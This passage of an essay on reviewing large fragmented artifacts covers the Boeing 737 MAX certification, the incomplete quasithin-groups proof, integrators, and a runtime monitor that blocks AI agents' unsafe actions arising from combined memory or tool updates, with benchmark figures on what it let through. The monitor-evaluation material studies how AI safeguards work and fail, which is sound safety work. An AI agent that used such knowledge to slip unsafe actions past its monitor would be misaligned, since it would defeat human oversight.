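Repairs and new errors cancel out when *F* equals *π* / (*π* + *r*). In the last revision of 13 of the programs, *π* was 0.37 and *r* was 0.029, so the two balance when about 93 per cent of answers are correct. Even a small rate of new errors can therefore stop progress well short of perfection, because a nearly correct document has many more correct statements to spoil than faults to repair. Across all 15 programs, the last revision fixed 21 answers and spoiled 21.

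The score depends on the old code, so a bug in that code would count as correct behaviour. The same AI model also wrote the questions, judged the answers and revised the text, which could hide its consistent mistakes. Erata and colleagues had people check some of the questions and findings. A new world model has no old program to supply the answers, so people would have to take them from experiments, past events or expert knowledge.

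For formal rules, Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing reviewers examples of what the rules would allow, or asking them to choose the valid specification from several, so that approval isn't the easy answer. They haven't tested either idea. For the capture-the-flag rules, an example of a player who reaches the flag and stays there would make the missing requirement obvious.

Choosing the examples is the hard part, because a reviewer who sees only cases where a model behaves sensibly has more reason to approve it. Many of the revealing cases also require several fragments at once. An engineer who can't read an epidemic model may still know what should happen to electricity demand when a lockdown begins, but nobody can show the engineer the predicted demand until someone has connected the epidemic model to a model of the grid.

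## Checking the assembled whole

Nobody is responsible for connecting the epidemic model to the grid model unless the organisers assign the job. In two well-documented cases, capable people reviewed many parts of something important, but nobody made sure that the whole was sound and complete.

### A flight-control function in pieces

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. On both flights, a software function called MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with members from NASA and ten aviation authorities, to examine how the aircraft's flight controls were approved. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), nobody had evaluated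 MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents that the FAA received.

Boeing had applied for approval of the MAX as a change to an earlier 737. The rules then required a new assessment only of the parts that had changed or that the changes affected. Many of the documents were revisions of old ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Information about it also went to groups in the approval process that had little contact with each other.

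Different organisations also gave the approvals. The FAA delegated some of them to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers. This office at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but the FAA later delegated that as well. JATR didn't consider delegation unsafe in itself, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

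Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, but it thought high speed was the critical case and didn't update the assessment. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E, so the approval was based on an analysis of a version that the finished aircraft didn't use.

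Boeing separately analyzed how sensor failures would affect the whole aircraft, but only for the worst case, in which one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air fails and the other gives a wrong reading. Boeing had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS had made a single wrong reading more dangerous, which an analysis of only the worst case couldn't show.

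Boeing also relied on pilots to correct any mistake MCAS made. It assumed they would respond within four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the stabiliser by only about 1.1 degrees. It also assumed they would undo each movement, so that repeated activations would be no worse than one. But a faulty angle sensor has other effects in the cockpit, and Boeing didn't adequately consider how these might distract the crew. The FAA group that assessed pilots' training needs wasn't fully aware of MCAS, partly because the draft crew manual no longer described it. After the crashes, the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, was concerned that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed.

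A reviewer with a good description of MCAS alone could have found part of the problem by asking what a single faulty sensor would do. JATR noted that the design didn't compare sensors or limit how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. But to judge how dangerous this was, the reviewer also needed to know about the low-speed extension, the other warnings and the pilots' training. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it made that judgement with hindsight, after two crashes.

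JATR's members recommended assessing each new function across the whole aircraft and rejecting descriptions scattered among documents. Boeing later supplied an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, and an expert board accepted it, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### A proof with a missing case

The classification of finite simple groups, the theorem about the building blocks of finite symmetry, took more than 100 mathematicians over 30 years. According to Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), the proof filled 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages when mathematicians officially declared it complete in 1981. (*A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) dates the announcement to 1983.) The part on quasithin groups was still unfinished at the time.

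Geoff Mason announced a classification of the quasithin groups in about 1980 but never published it. A few people received a long manuscript slowly, one section at a time. Until the 1990s, few people understood that the manuscript was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher wrote a continuation that began where the manuscript ended and assumed the results Mason said he had proved. In assume-guarantee terms, the continuation relied on a guarantee that nobody had checked, and some of the lemmas behind it appeared to be missing. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full proof in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages.

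Journal referees judge only the papers they receive, so they had no chance to reject the quasithin paper, which had not been submitted. Other authors could treat the case as finished because a respected colleague had announced it. MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, which reprints part of Aschbacher's 2004 account, adds that the original proof used some "well-known" results whose proofs were scattered through the literature or had never appeared there. Mathematicians found other gaps over the years and closed most of them quickly.

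Confidence in the theorem therefore depended partly on trust between colleagues. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that any good account of the theorem's status as knowledge has to be social. The trust was justified in one sense, since the theorem survived. But for about two decades mathematicians used it to solve other problems while part of its proof was missing, and an engineer who forgets a component can't count on the omission being harmless.

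The simplest protection is a register that lists every case, its published proof and the people who have checked it. Such a register would have shown that the quasithin case had no published proof. Somebody also has to confirm that the list covers every possible case, which is itself a mathematical question. Both tasks take much less work than writing thousands of pages of proof.

Proof-checking software like Lean can keep such a register automatically. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares a mathematician who uses Lean to a program manager who sets out a project's structure while other people fill the holes. Lean reports any hole that remains. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the Lean proof of the theorem that Claude wrote over 11 days. That proof couldn't have passed as complete with a case missing.

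### Someone responsible for the whole

Most artifacts have no proof checker, so an integrator, who may be one person or a small team, has to do this work. The integrator keeps the list of fragments and connections, matches each assumption with a guarantee, and sends fragments back for review when something they depend on changes. This can catch missing parts, unreviewed connections and outdated approvals, but the integrator is less likely to notice that two details conflict, because nobody can read 10,000 fragments closely.

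Integrators also depend on what other people tell them. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how design changes would affect the whole aircraft. JATR's members saw no harm in consulting the pilots if they had good information, but the scattered documents made it doubtful that they did. JATR's members recommended a safety group independent of the designers, with authority to influence the design. An integrator without such authority may find a problem but be unable to stop the release.

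Checking the whole mainly takes the time of experienced people, who are often scarcer than reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives figures for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where area chairs combine the reviewers' reports and help make decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60 per cent and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 32 per cent. The average number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

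In the running example, spending five minutes on each of the 50,000 connections would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time. Several integrators would have to share the work and somebody would have to coordinate them, though that is still easier than coordinating 10,000 reviewers.

### Overlapping fragments

Organisers can also let fragments overlap. Suppose 30 people each review ten pages of a 300-page specification. If everyone also reads the first five pages of the next person's fragment, the total reading grows by about half. Any two passages up to five pages apart then have at least one reader in common, and a second person checks the shared pages for local errors. A contradiction between page 3 and page 240 still goes unnoticed, so it is better to base the overlap on which parts depend on each other, for example by giving the reviewer of a method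 some of the code that calls it.

Researchers don't seem to have directly compared overlapping fragments with separate ones. The nearest example is again the classification of finite simple groups. Solomon's *Afterword to the Article “A Brief History of the Classification…”* (2018) describes several projects that are reworking the proof by different methods. If they all succeed, most of the proof will exist in two substantially different versions, so a mistake in one would be less likely to affect the theorem.

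Solomon calls this a "belt-and-suspenders" approach and justifies it by the many results that depend on the theorem. It also takes a great deal of work. One of the projects had produced seven volumes by 2018 and still wasn't finished. Most organisations couldn't do everything twice, but they could do it for the definitions that most other fragments use.

Joint review goes further, because one person reads two connected fragments to check whether they fit together. It can catch a conflict between any two fragments listed as connected, however far apart they are, but not a conflict like the one between the three valve rules, where every pair is consistent.

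### End-to-end tests

Testing the assembled artifact can expose errors that involve any number of fragments, including errors in connections that nobody listed. But a test exposes an error only if it creates the conditions in which the error matters. The organisers also have to build a working whole and a realistic environment to test it in, which may be impossible for a model of events that have never happened.

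A failed test also may not show what to fix. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the hypothetical example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The system looks up their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response. The employee's passing stress ends up in a formal report. Testing the complete chatbot can show that it overreacts, but not whether the fault is in the extra messages, the classification or the way the system responds to it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how components affect one another as well as test the final product.

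Fixing what a test finds can cause new problems. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because flight tests had revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall, but it didn't update the safety assessment for the new version. When a check of the whole leads to a change, the changed fragments and everything connected to them need another review.

### Checking combinations as they become active

Some combinations never occur during testing, so Zhang and colleagues designed their monitor for AI agents to work during use. It works as follows.

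1. When the agent saves a new item, such as a memory or a tool, software consults a record of which existing items interact, and proposes combinations that include the new one.
2. A small language model discards the implausible combinations, and the software adds the rest to the record.
3. While the agent works, the monitor keeps track of which items are involved in the current decision.
4. Once every item in a recorded combination is involved, the monitor checks whether the combination is safe, and blocks the agent's action if it isn't.

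In the earlier banking example, the monitor intervenes when a request first involves both Bob's new permission and the new account. A recorded combination can have more than two items, so the method can in principle also handle dangerous combinations of three.

The researchers compared the monitor with other safeguards on the 43 pairs of updates that had failed together. The table shows how many failures each safeguard let through.

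| Safeguard | AgentDojo (157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (11 pairs) | Agent Security Bench (1,243 pairs) | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 | none |
| Retesting the whole agent after updates | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77 to 138 s |
| Retesting selected changes | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17 to 34 s |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 to 140 s |
| Monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 to 33 s |

The monitor let through at most 1.27 per cent of the pairs on any benchmark, while checking between 20.1 and 33.6 per cent of the agent's proposed actions. It did almost as well as checking every action, in about a quarter of the time. Retesting the whole agent let through 12 of the 43 failures, probably because the tests didn't always use both updates.

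The results are probably better than an organisation could expect in practice, because the monitor checked combinations against the benchmark's own definition of a safety violation, which the researchers also used to decide what counted as a failure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the monitor checks at the right moments, but a weak test of whether it can recognise danger without being given a definition. The comparison covered only pairs, so it doesn't show how many of the 18 dangerous triples the monitor would stop. It is also unclear how many useful actions the monitor blocked, because the researchers don't give a success rate for the agents without a safeguard.

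Checking more actions doesn't always stop more failures. The monitor normally searched its record up to three links away from a new item. On AgentDojo, searching four links away raised the share of actions checked from 34 to 48 per cent but stopped no more failures. Searching only two links away let four failures through, compared with two at the normal setting.

Monitoring can also catch errors that got past every earlier check, but only once the artifact is in use. This is useful for an agent whose actions the monitor can block, but much less useful for an aircraft in flight, unless the pilots can safely take over.

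People who rely on a monitor may also get worse at working without one. In one observational study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes could have contributed, but organisations that depend on automatic monitoring have good reason to keep testing people without it.

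### Dividing a review budget

An organisation that can run only some of these checks has to decide when to stop reviewing single fragments. In the running example, half of the 2,000 local errors are hard to see, and 1 per cent of the 50,000 connected pairs conflict, which makes 500 interaction errors. A fifth round of fragment review removes about 72 local errors and a sixth about 50. If reviewers instead check 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, they cover a fifth of the pairs and about 100 of the interaction errors. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, they find about 60 of those errors.

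If all reviews cost the same and all errors do equal harm, the organisation should review every fragment five times and then switch to reviewing pairs of fragments. Each further round of fragment review finds fewer errors than the last, whereas the next 10,000 pair reviews will find about 60 more errors as long as they cover new pairs.

The answer changes with the assumptions. Let *r* be the share of connected pairs that conflict, *p* the detection rate for those conflicts, *s* the harm an interaction error does compared with a local one, and *c* the cost of a pair review compared with a fragment review. Pair reviews are the better choice when

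*r* × *p* × *s* / *c*

is greater than the number of local errors that one more fragment review would find on average. That number is 0.0072 in the fifth round and 0.0050 in the sixth. The table keeps *p* at 60 per cent. Its fourth column gives the benefit of spending the cost of one fragment round on pairs, measured in local errors of equal harm.

| Pairs that conflict | Cost of a pair review | Harm of an interaction error | Benefit | Fragment rounds to do first |
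|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | same | same | 60 | 5 |
| 0.1% | same | same | 6 | 11 |
| 5% | same | same | 300 | 1 or 2 |
| 1% | double | same | 30 | 7 |
| 1% | same | 5 times | 300 | 1 or 2 |
| 1% | double | 5 times | 150 | 3 |

Uber measured a 5 per cent conflict rate for two pending changes. At that rate, pair reviews are as productive as the second round of fragment review. If an interaction error does 20 times as much harm as a local one, they are as productive as the first round. An organisation that builds aircraft should therefore start checking connections early, even if it expects few conflicts.

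Reviewers can choose the pairs most likely to conflict instead of choosing at random. According to JATR, some aviation authorities decide what to examine by how critical it is, how new it is and what has gone wrong before. If a similar method could pick out a fifth of the pairs that contained half of the conflicts, 10,000 reviews of those pairs would find 150 interaction errors, instead of the 60 expected from random selection.

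The table also assumes that pair reviewers look only for conflicts. If they read both fragments as carefully as they would read each one alone, a pair review takes twice as long but also counts as a review of each fragment. For the fifth round, the organisers could divide the fragments into 5,000 connected pairs and give each reviewer a pair. The round would take the same total time and remove the same 72 local errors, but it would also find about 30 interaction errors. This works only if people stay as attentive with twice as much to read. Baum's reviewers missed many more errors in large changes than in small ones, though they also spent less time on each line.

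A trial on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, at a tenth of the cost of a fragment round, can give a rough estimate of the share of pairs that conflict. Reviewers should find about 6 conflicts if the rate is 1 per cent, 30 if it is 5 per cent, and one or none if it is 0.1 per cent. If reviewers are worse at spotting conflicts than the organisers assume, the true rate will be higher than the trial suggests.
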